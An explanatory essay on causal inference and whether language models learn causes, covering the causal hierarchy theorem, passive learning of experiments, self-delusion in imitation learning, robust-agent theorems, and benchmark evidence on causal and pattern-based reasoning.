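- **Intervention**, written P(y | do(x)), is about what happens when someone acts. How often would treatment succeed if everyone received B?
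- **A counterfactual** is about what would have happened in a case that went differently. Would this patient, whose treatment with B failed, have recovered with A?

A structural causal model can answer all three. It consists of background variables that come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from background variables and other observed ones. In the kidney-stone case, one function sets the stone size, another sets the treatment from the stone size and the doctor's other reasons, and a third sets the outcome from the treatment, the stone size and luck.

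To represent an intervention, we replace the function for one variable with a constant and leave the rest alone. If everyone receives B, the treatment no longer depends on stone size. With t for treatment and s for stone size, the two kinds of probability are:

P(y | t) = Σₛ P(y | t, s) · P(s | t)

P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | t, s) · P(s)

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, which is the mix of stone sizes among patients who received the treatment in the first formula and among all patients in the second. The second formula is correct only if stone size is the sole confounder.

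Bareinboim and colleagues also give an invented example that involves the third level. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease. A drug raises the survival rate of resistant people from 70% to 100% but lowers everyone else's from 30% to 0%. Only resistant people have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients who have it.

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
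|---|---|---|
| Survival among those who took it or did not | 74% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone took it or nobody did | 25% | 40% |

The drug looks excellent in the first row because most of those who took it were resistant. Giving it to everyone would be disastrous. Under the doctors' practice, 44% of the population survives, which is more than if everyone or no one took the drug.

We can also ask a counterfactual question about this population, such as how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. To answer it, we work out which background conditions fit what happened, change the treatment, and compute the new outcome. Only about 2% would have lived, because nearly all of them lacked resistance. A randomised trial can measure the effects of an intervention, since a coin toss replaces the doctors' function for choosing a treatment, but no trial can treat a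 patient who has already died without the drug. Pearl notes in *3 layer causal hierarchy* that computing a counterfactual requires structural equations, or at least some knowledge of their properties.

### What observation leaves open

Two structural causal models can produce identical data but predict different results from an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair in which half of all patients receive a treatment and half recover, with no association between the two. In the first model, the treatment has no effect. In the second, two coin tosses determine how each patient responds. Patients whose first toss is heads recover with or without treatment. Those with tails and then heads recover only if treated, and those with two tails never recover. Doctors treat a patient only when the two tosses match, so they never treat anyone who would benefit.

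| Recovery rate | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received the treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who did not | 50% | 50% |
| If everyone received it | 50% | 75% |
| If nobody received it | 50% | 50% |

Even unlimited data about who was treated and who recovered would not distinguish these models. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues generalises the example. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but differs in the effects of some intervention. There is also one that gives the same results under every intervention but differs on some counterfactual. The exceptions are negligible, in the sense that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a similar result using a different definition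 of "negligible".

The gap can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models with n variables in which a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, but the information needed to answer the interventional questions grows with the square of n, even for someone with unlimited observational data.

The theorem applies when nothing is assumed beyond the data. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that causal inference is possible but requires further assumptions. In the kidney-stone case, it was enough to assume that stone size came before the treatment and that there were no other confounders.

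### The argument that language models cannot learn causes

The theorem seems to support a simple argument:

1. A language model learns only from observed data.
2. Observed data do not in general determine the effects of interventions.
3. So a language model learns nothing about causes.

Pearl has made a similar argument about machine learning in general. A system that optimises some property of its data without reference to the outside world is, in his words, "back to level-1 of the hierarchy". According to *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023), he has also called large models "castles in the air".

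The second premise is a theorem, but the first uses "observed" loosely. A model observes text in the sense that it doesn't choose what the text contains, but that text can describe experiments as well as observations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the experimental results in a scientific paper don't become observational data when somebody reads about them. Training text is full of drug trials, repair manuals and accounts of debugging, in which people changed something and recorded what happened.

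The theorem compares observation and intervention for the same set of variables. In a corpus, the variables are words, and their frequencies alone do not determine what people would write if someone changed their habits. But the text can still contain information about medicine. A reader can learn the effect of an intervention from the sentence "In a randomised trial, 25% of patients survived with the drug and 40% without it." An analyst can also find necessary assumptions in text, such as that surgeons prefer open surgery for large stones.

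The first premise is also false of most current assistants, because reinforcement learning trains them on the results of their own answers as well as on fixed text. A coding agent, for example, intervenes on a program when it changes a line and runs the code to get the result.

A different version of the argument starts from word order. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, note that a model predicts each token from the ones before it, although a sentence may mention an effect before its cause. They conclude that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge that they met in training and struggle to deduce anything new. But predicting words in order does not commit a model to treating earlier words as causes. Any joint probability can be split in either order:

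P(rain, closure) = P(rain) · P(closure | rain) = P(closure) · P(rain | closure)

Both forms are correct whether or not rain closes the school. Word-by-word prediction therefore doesn't give a model the direction of causation, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning it either. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on many wordings of the same fact may get the direction right.

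### Statistical training and causal content

The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. If the data don't determine an effect, a learner has no guarantee of getting it right. But it may still adopt a causal model that fits the data, and that model may be correct. People are in the same position whenever they infer a cause from observation alone.

The argument depends on a more general inference, that an LLM trained by statistics contains no causal model. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a version of this inference in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*. They argue that LLMs are stochastic at the core, and so lack explicit representations of meaning, truth and causality and only appear to reason from effects to explanations.

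The first phrase describes how developers set a model's parameters, whereas the second is a claim about what those parameters compute. A randomised trial shows how the two can differ. Suppose a researcher assigns a treatment by tossing a coin, then calculates the average outcome in each group. This is elementary statistics, and a computer could do it by minimising a prediction error, much as a language model's training does. Yet the result is an estimate of P(y | do(x)), because the researcher assigned the treatment at random.

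A language model could have learned causal relations even without an explicit representation of them. Nobody writes structural equations into the model, but nobody writes in grammar either, and training still produces grammatical text. Lowering the prediction loss on text about machines, illnesses and accidents may favour parameters that track what affects what, but it may also favour memorised phrases. Establishing which of these a particular model has learned requires examining the model itself, not just its training objective.

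### The causal parrot hypothesis

Zečević and colleagues accept that text can contain causal facts. They call this a "loop hole" in the hierarchy theorem, and argue that using it does not amount to causal inference. For example, somebody could infer that higher altitude causes lower temperature from measurements in many places, or read it in Wikipedia. In another of their examples, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), probably because rich countries have more of both. A program cannot tell from those two columns of figures alone whether chocolate produces laureates, but it can learn that it doesn't by training on articles about the correlation.

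They formalise the idea with a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables include facts about the causal structure of another model. Let M₁ describe chocolate, wealth and prizes, and let M₂ describe the texts people write about them. M₂ is meta to M₁ if we can answer interventional questions about M₁ from the observational distribution of M₂. A language model trained on those texts could then answer a question about an intervention correctly by learning an ordinary correlation between questions and answers.

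Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only because the relevant fact appeared in the training data and repeating it minimised the training error. Models would then be "causal parrots", only as accurate as the text they learned from. Proving the conjecture would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text, showing that those facts are the answers that minimise the training loss, and showing that models give those answers. They regard the first two steps as infeasible or extremely difficult, and test only the third.

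Their distinction between reciting and inferring is useful, but they draw it oddly by suggesting that understanding means learning from physical measurements rather than from reading. By that standard, most people do not understand why mountain tops are cold, since they learned it from a teacher or a book. A better test is whether a system can use a causal fact to answer a question the text does not cover. Someone who has read that temperature falls with altitude and that water expands when it freezes can work out that moving a full water tank up a mountain may crack it. That person is reasoning about an intervention using facts learned from reading.

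The conjecture is least convincing for questions about causal chains between invented things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 correctly answered all six it was given, although no training document could have stated the answers. However, the prompt supplied the individual links, so the model only had to combine causal facts, not discover them. Working out the causes in an unfamiliar system from raw data is harder, and the hierarchy theorem applies most directly to that task.

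### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether a model could learn how to discover causes by studying records of other people's experiments. They first argue that it could in principle. Suppose the records show an expert who sets each variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the result to reach a goal. A model can copy the experimental routine because it is always the same. Once the model has carried out the experiments on a new system, it has all the information it needs to choose the right action.

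The first test used systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links each time. The learner trained only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. D never affected E in the training examples, even indirectly, but in the test it lay on the strongest path to E. The learner had five steps to experiment, and then had to make E as high as possible.

The learner achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert strategy significantly better than they matched simpler rules, including two based on correlations and one that repeated whatever action had given the highest value. In a follow-up with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the learner experimented on the right five even when that combination had never appeared in training. At test time, it could not find the new links by watching alone and had to intervene.

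Explanations can partly substitute for experiments. In another task, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not show which property mattered. Learners that also had to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when no single object was unique in all three properties. The same method worked for other properties.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments in which a property such as colour or shape mattered. The model could experiment and choose correctly when texture mattered instead, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

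This is good evidence against the claim that passive training limits a model to correlations, but weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. The causal systems tested had only a few variables, no feedback loops and a small set of possible experiments. The records came from an expert who experimented thoroughly, whereas most writing about causes reports much less careful investigation. A chatbot without tools also cannot run experiments in the world, although it can ask the user to try something and report back.

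### When a model treats its own output as evidence

Imitating an expert can go wrong when the expert knows something the model does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box gets opened contains the prize.

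Now the model has to choose, without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, since the expert opened each one half the time. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that it will find the prize. The right probability is one half:

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

The prize's location is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and the outcome. The expert's choice was evidence about the location, but the model's own choice is not. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating it as evidence a self-delusion.

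A gambling machine with five arms shows how the error lasts. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. In the records, an expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model does not know which arm is best, tries arm 3 and wins nothing. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that arm 3 is the best:

| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
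|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing arm 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After arm 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the middle column, the model ends up more confident in arm 3 than it was at the start, even though the only real evidence counted against that arm. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs when it treated its own choices as evidence, but it had found the best arm by the end of every run when it treated them as interventions.

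Text creates the same problem. A biographer who writes a date of birth has usually looked it up, so the written date is good evidence of the real one. A date that a model has guessed is not evidence, but the model predicts the next token from either date in the same way. This may be one reason one error leads to more in long answers. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's ordering system that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says it is cheeseburgers again.

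Ortega and colleagues propose a different training signal for each kind of token. For observations, which come from outside the model, ordinary prediction training is correct, and they call it factual teaching. For actions, the model chooses first, and the expert then shows what the expert would have done in the same situation. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, while the model's own choice stays in the record. They call this counterfactual teaching. In the example with the boxes, the expert's answer agrees with the model's guess only half the time, so the model learns that its guess is not evidence of where the prize is. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts also corrects this particular mistake, because the box it opens contains the prize only half the time.

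In general, recorded demonstrations cannot replace the live expert. If the model opens box 1 when the recorded expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Using the outcome from another record, in which the expert did open box 1, brings back the confounder. More records of the same kind would not help. The passive learners of Lampinen and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because the record also included the results of the experiments their expert used to choose its final action.

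Self-delusion matters less when the context already contains the hidden information. If a retrieved document gives the poet's birthday, the model's own earlier words have little effect on what it infers about the date. The demonstration used a simulated gambling machine rather than a language model, so it shows how the error can arise, but not how common it is in current assistants.

### What adapting to change requires

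A prediction based on association can be accurate until conditions change. A program trained on the old kidney-stone records would forecast 78% success for treatment A and 83% for B, and it would be right as long as doctors chose treatments in the usual way. If the hospital began assigning treatments by coin toss, the success rates would be about 83% for A and 78% for B. To adapt without new data, the program would need to represent how stone size affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

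Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a formal version of this observation in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, δ, the difference between the best achievable average score and its own. They show that if an agent has zero regret under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment, anyone who knows its decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its score. If the regret is small but nonzero, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under such changes.

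A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal a causal effect. An agent wins a bet if it correctly predicts whether a patient will recover, so it bets on recovery whenever the probability exceeds one half. Let p be the unknown probability of recovery if everyone takes a certain drug. We tell the agent that with probability q the patient is guaranteed to recover, and that otherwise the patient will take the drug. The chance of recovery is then q + (1 − q)p. Because the agent's bet depends on p, we can work out p from the value of q at which the bet changes, without the agent stating it. If the bet changes at q = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, so p = 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

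The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent performs well under every mixture of local interventions, including those on variables it cannot observe. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a set amount.
- The agent receives a description of each change. Richens and Everitt note that this makes its task easier, so an agent that adapts without being told must have at least as much causal knowledge.
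- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, because otherwise a fixed habit would do.
- The agent's decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine its score. This covers diagnosis and prediction but not most sequences of actions, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions.

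No language model comes close to performing well under every such change, so the theorem doesn't show that any of them contains a complete causal model. It does show that a system can't reliably handle a very wide range of changes if it has only a record of which things go together. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did the job as well would need the same knowledge.

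This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. If a system adapts well, its causal information must have come from a source other than observation alone, such as reports of experiments, its own interventions or correct assumptions built into its design. Richens and Everitt stress that rewarding a system for adapting creates an incentive to learn a causal model but cannot make the model learnable when the training data do not determine it.

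Narrower abilities require less causal knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue many different goals over several steps. It also shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world. A system may therefore do well on many tasks with an incomplete causal model, and the gaps may become apparent only when a task or setting changes.

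## Whether a model's answers can show causal reasoning

If a system can do well on many tasks with an incomplete causal model, its correct answers don't show how much of a causal model it has. The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeps those in which one side always replies sensibly, and stores them in a machine. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the user replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences.

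This machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, would converse as well as a person, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every good reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The quality of the games is no evidence that the man is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

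Nobody could build Blockhead, because it would have to store too many conversations. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words (a figure Block picks arbitrarily) and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) turned this into an argument for testing behaviour. He calculated from the physical limits on storing and sending information that a memorising machine could pass a conversation test of no more than a few seconds. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises this result. Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, since he is arguing against a definition of intelligence, but the physical limit matters more to someone testing a real model.

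*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the view of some sceptics that language models are rough approximations of Blockhead, an imagined machine that looks up its answers in a stored table. Such a table can't answer questions it doesn't cover. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12. If a table covers 90% of all possible questions, the chance that it covers all 50 questions drawn at random is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fresh questions from a large enough range can therefore rule out a table, though no finite set of right answers proves how a model produced them.

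A model that doesn't rely on a look-up table may still use shortcuts that work on most questions, such as treating whichever event the text mentions first as the cause. To detect a shortcut, a test needs questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveyed evidence from models' answers and internal mechanisms and concluded, with some qualifications, that language models are more than approximate look-up tables.

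### Known causes and formal questions

The simplest tests use cause-effect pairs that people already know, as in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues. For example, a model might be asked whether altitude affects temperature or temperature affects altitude. Many books contain the answer, so a correct response doesn't show whether the model inferred it or recalled it.

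Formal questions avoid this problem by supplying everything needed for the answer. CLadder (2023) generates its questions from causal graphs and structural causal models. A question in this style could give the mix of patients and each kidney-stone treatment's success rate for small and large stones, then ask which treatment would do better if everyone received it. The model has to use the numbers in the question, and the writer can change them so that the better treatment has the worse overall success rate.

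Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, removed real-world subjects altogether. Each question in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists the correlations among two to six lettered variables and proposes a causal claim. The model must judge whether the claim follows. For example, suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A and B are independent. There are no hidden variables, and no effects cancel out exactly. Does A directly cause C?

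Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. It follows that A causes C, because A and B would be correlated if C caused both or if one affected the other through C. The only remaining possibility is that A and B both cause C. But if A and B are correlated and become independent once we know C, it does not follow that A causes C, since A may affect B through C, B may affect A through C, or C may cause both.

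Only 15% of the claims in the test were valid, so a program that rejected all of them would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
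| GPT-4, April 2023 | 20.9% | 47.7% | 29.1% |
| GPT-3 Curie, which accepted every claim | 15.2% | 100% | 26.4% |
| Random guessing | 15.1% | 31.3% | 20.4% |
| Rejecting every claim | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 scored well above random guessing, but less than three points above what accepting everything would have scored. The best of the 17 models, a small one called BART, scored 33.4%.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 206,000 similar questions. The best model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 94.7%, but its score fell to 55.5% when they reworded the claims and to 67.9% when they renamed the variables from A, B and C to Z, Y and X. Neither change affects the logic, so much of the original score must have come from patterns in the wording. If the published questions leaked into a later model's training data, that model could also score highly without being able to solve new ones,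 so Jin and colleagues recommend the benchmark only for models that haven't seen it.

Their scores are now out of date, although *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) still cited them as evidence that existing models "overwhelmingly struggle" with the task. By then, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, had improved the results of five models without further training. They split each question into the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal structure. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the links between variables that are independent, and then determines the direction of the remaining links. The gains persisted when the variables were renamed and the questions reworded. The models could evidently carry out much of the procedure once somebody had chosen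 it for them, but choosing the procedure is also part of causal reasoning.

### Fresh and altered questions

Another way to prevent recall is to test a model on text newer than its training data. Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 from news published after 1 January 2024, later than the training data of all four models they tested. One item asks what would result from developing railway stations as social hubs. A model answered that this would make public transport more accessible, which misses the purpose of the change. All four models did worse on CausalProbe-2024 than on older benchmarks. The strongest, Claude 3 Opus, got less than 70% right on the hard version, and LLaMA 2 7B got about half right.

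Chi and colleagues take the lower scores as support for their view that models mostly recall causes. But the new questions may just be harder, since the hard version was meant to test whether models could reject misleading false causes. Testing people on both the old and new questions would help separate the two explanations. If people's scores fell just as far, the age of the text would not explain the models' lower scores. Chi and colleagues also raised the models' scores with a method that retrieved general background knowledge and restated the model's goal, so some failures may have come from missing knowledge. This kind of benchmark also goes out of date quickly, because news from early 2024 is no longer new to models trained since.

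Testers can also keep a familiar question and change its details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made some questions harder by adding steps. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces the total to $18. These questions test arithmetic rather than causal reasoning, but the method suits any kind of reasoning.

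Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and each condition added to a question lowered it further. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the range of scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

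They also treat the spread of scores as a sign of fragile reasoning. Across the 50 sets of 100 questions, the best and worst scores of Gemma 2 9B were more than 12 points apart, and those of Phi-3.5-mini about 15. But chance could produce a spread of this size. If a model has an 85% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

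and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 16 points apart. The spread shows that the models made mistakes, but it is poor evidence that particular numbers confused them. The fall in average accuracy is better evidence.

Irrelevant facts caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the models, adding irrelevant facts cut accuracy by up to 65%. The accuracy of o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, also dropped significantly. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant fact.

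Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that the models match patterns instead of reasoning formally. The kiwi error fits that explanation, because school problems that mention a few unusual items often require subtracting them. However, people learn the same habit. The researchers write that they wouldn't expect a schoolchild who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only the names changed, but they didn't test schoolchildren. They also measured the falls in accuracy in 2024, before most of today's reasoning models existed.

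### When the right answer is improbable text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that pretraining affects models' answers. They gave models tasks with a fixed procedure, such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The steps are the same whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words, but the models were more accurate when the right answer was a more probable sequence of words.

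As a rough illustration, suppose the correct message is an odd one, and a model's attempt at decoding favours it over an ordinary message by 4 to 1. If the ordinary message is ten times as probable as text, the combined odds are 10 to 4 for the ordinary message, so the model will probably answer wrongly. If writing out each letter strengthens the decoding evidence to, say, 100 to 1, the odds become 100 to 10 for the correct message. Step-by-step working should therefore reduce the effect of probability but may not remove it entirely.

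Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this idea, that word co-occurrence and other surface patterns can explain everything a model does. They designed tasks in which the right answer was always very improbable as text. They described invented languages to the models without examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers from each model for each set of rules.

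In one experiment, they listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. They asked for an ordinary English story in one prompt and a story in a new language made of these pairs in another. A third prompt asked for an ordinary story without showing the list. These are the median shares of rare pairs in the output, after the researchers had removed material that wasn't part of the story:

| Request | GPT-4o | OLMo 2 | Qwen3 with thinking |
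|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story, no list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, list in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 57% | 71% | 63% |

The list alone had a small effect, so the models were not just repeating what they had read. In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions also asked for an unrelated meaning, every model chose verbs less similar to the original ones, although verbs that appear together in English usually have related meanings.

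Translation between two invented languages was harder. In the first, -qw marks the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. Copying an ending therefore always gives the wrong tense, and the models had to follow about 15 such rules at once. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were. That is a low standard, but Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched the answer key exactly, which would be very hard to do by chance.

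The hardest translation used digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt. The median score, where 1 is a match with the answer key, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking and 0.06 for GPT-4o, the next best. OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

Leakage is an unlikely explanation. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They couldn't search GPT-4o's private training data, but the rules are so peculiar that the answers are unlikely to appear there either.

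Qwen3 also gives some indication of how much of the probability effect remains in reasoning models, because the same model ran with thinking on and off. On a score that averages exact and near matches, thinking raised the result for the hardest translation from 0.18 to 0.37, but for the easier one only from 0.32 to 0.38. Thinking helped more when the answer looked less like ordinary text, though the two tasks also differ in other ways. Zimmerman and colleagues warn against relying on the exact values. They also report that every model, including Qwen3 with thinking, did worse when the output had an unfamiliar form.

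The results are strong evidence against the strong parrot view for GPT-4o and Qwen3. The evidence is much weaker for Llama 3, the only base model in the study. Llama 3 followed some of the other rules, but it used rare pairs in the new language no more reliably than when it had only seen the list. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have shown abstraction based on the meaning of instructions, and do not claim to have shown reasoning. Their tasks also involved no causes, so a model that can apply their 15 grammatical rules may still be unable to work out what would happen if someone intervened in an unfamiliar system.

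### The same mistakes in people and models

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday causes by asking them to complete short stories with one of two options. In one story, there is coffee on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is colder, because the coffee is not on the stove. Other stories asked for the likely cause of an event or the direction of an object after someone turns around.

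People chose the expected answer 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Gemma 4 31B, the next most accurate open-weight model after DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as people. These scores are far more recent than those for Corr2Cause or GSM-Symbolic, though newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1.

Details that should not matter changed people's answers. In the coffee story, 79% of people chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did when the story mentioned stew instead. Models made similar errors. Gemma 4 12B, the model that best matched people, was right only 61% of the time, and the types of question it got wrong most often were largely the ones people got wrong most often, with a correlation of 0.89. Carelessness does not explain the human errors, because people in a second group of 70 who got a question wrong tended to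 get it wrong again when they saw it later.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They looked for heads that responded either to content, such as a change from a painting to a mountain, or to an abstract relation, such as a change from north to south. Turning off the content heads in Gemma 4 12B made its answers much less like people's, while turning off the relation heads had less effect than turning off heads at random.

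This supports Studdiford and Lupyan's conclusion that models resemble people mainly because of pattern matching. It is weaker evidence about how models get answers right. People's errors depended heavily on content, so the heads that respond to content should matter most for reproducing those errors. They found a similar pattern for accuracy, but with much less statistical support. They also could not inspect the best-performing systems, which resembled people less because they avoided many human mistakes.

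Some of the answers counted as mistakes may be reasonable. Almost everyone answers that the stew gets warmer, probably because they assume Ali turned on the stove to heat it. That is a sensible reading of a very short story, and it uses causal knowledge about stoves and cooks. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the questions are somewhat ambiguous. A model with a higher score may therefore be better at reading a story literally rather than at understanding causes.

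The two studies appear to disagree because they use different ideas of a pattern. Zimmerman and colleagues reject the parrot view, which explains a model's answers by surface regularities such as which symbols appear together, but they accept that almost anything a model does is pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. Studdiford and Lupyan find pattern matching, but they include knowledge at several levels of abstraction. The same model could follow the rules of an invented language and still give a different answer when coffee becomes stew. Calling a model's method "pattern matching" does not settle whether the model reasons, unless the critic also says which patterns and applies the same standard to people.

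### What would count against the sceptical view

Floridi and colleagues made the sceptical case in December 2025. On their account, a model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may list a weak battery and thick oil, then pick the battery, because mechanics' explanations in its training text have that form. The answer has the structure of an inference to the best explanation, which means comparing hypotheses and choosing the one that best explains the facts. But the model has only generated a likely explanation and hasn't tested it against the car.

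This is a fair description of a chatbot that answers from one sentence and cannot examine the car, though a mechanic on the telephone would have the same limitation. But Floridi and colleagues also treat models' successes as imitation, and if every good answer counts as better imitation, no answer could be evidence of reasoning. They suggest that models outperform people where training supplied similar examples, and they call the imitation more convincing when newer models give better explanations. They regard the hidden working of reasoning models as more token completion, and argue that adding an "abduction engine" to a future model would only confirm that current ones lack it.

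Their claim that a model may fail when a puzzle has a slight twist, while people can adapt, is easier to test. The kiwi problem supports the first half for models of 2024. The coffee and stew questions count against the comparison with people, who also failed to adapt and did worse than two of the models. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. That result is harder still to explain as a familiar answer in a new form, because the prevailing belief was that the hypothesis was true.

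A fairer test would define success in advance. Researchers could invent a causal system after a model's training had ended, describe some experiments on it, and ask about interventions that the description does not cover. They could rename the parts, reword the questions, add irrelevant facts, and make the right answer unlikely as a piece of text. They would also give the same questions to people. If the model's accuracy stayed high through these changes, and fell no more than people's did, the claim that it relies on familiar wording would be wrong for that kind of problem. If its accuracy collapsed when only the names changed, sceptics would have good evidence for their view.

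A sceptic could accept the high score and still deny that the model reasons, as Block does with his machine. The disagreement would then be about the process inside the model or the meaning of "reasoning", and more right answers would not resolve it. Wrong answers would not resolve it either, because someone who says that the stew gets warmer may still know how a stove works.

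## Evidence from inside models and its limits for deployed systems

Researchers who have a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can directly test an explanation of its answers. For example, if they suspect that a model tracks the board while predicting moves in a game, they can alter the part of its internal state that seems to represent the board and check whether its next prediction fits the altered board.

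A correct move or a successful probe is weaker evidence than a change in the model's answer after researchers alter its internal numbers. A model could arrive at a correct move in many ways, and it may not use what the probe reads. The moves played so far are a confounder because they determine both the internal numbers and the right prediction. Changing the numbers by hand breaks their link to the moves, much as assigning treatment by coin toss breaks its link to stone size. The test is most convincing when researchers name the new answer in advance, because damaging a model will often change its answer, but seldom to the one they named.

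### A game board inside a small model

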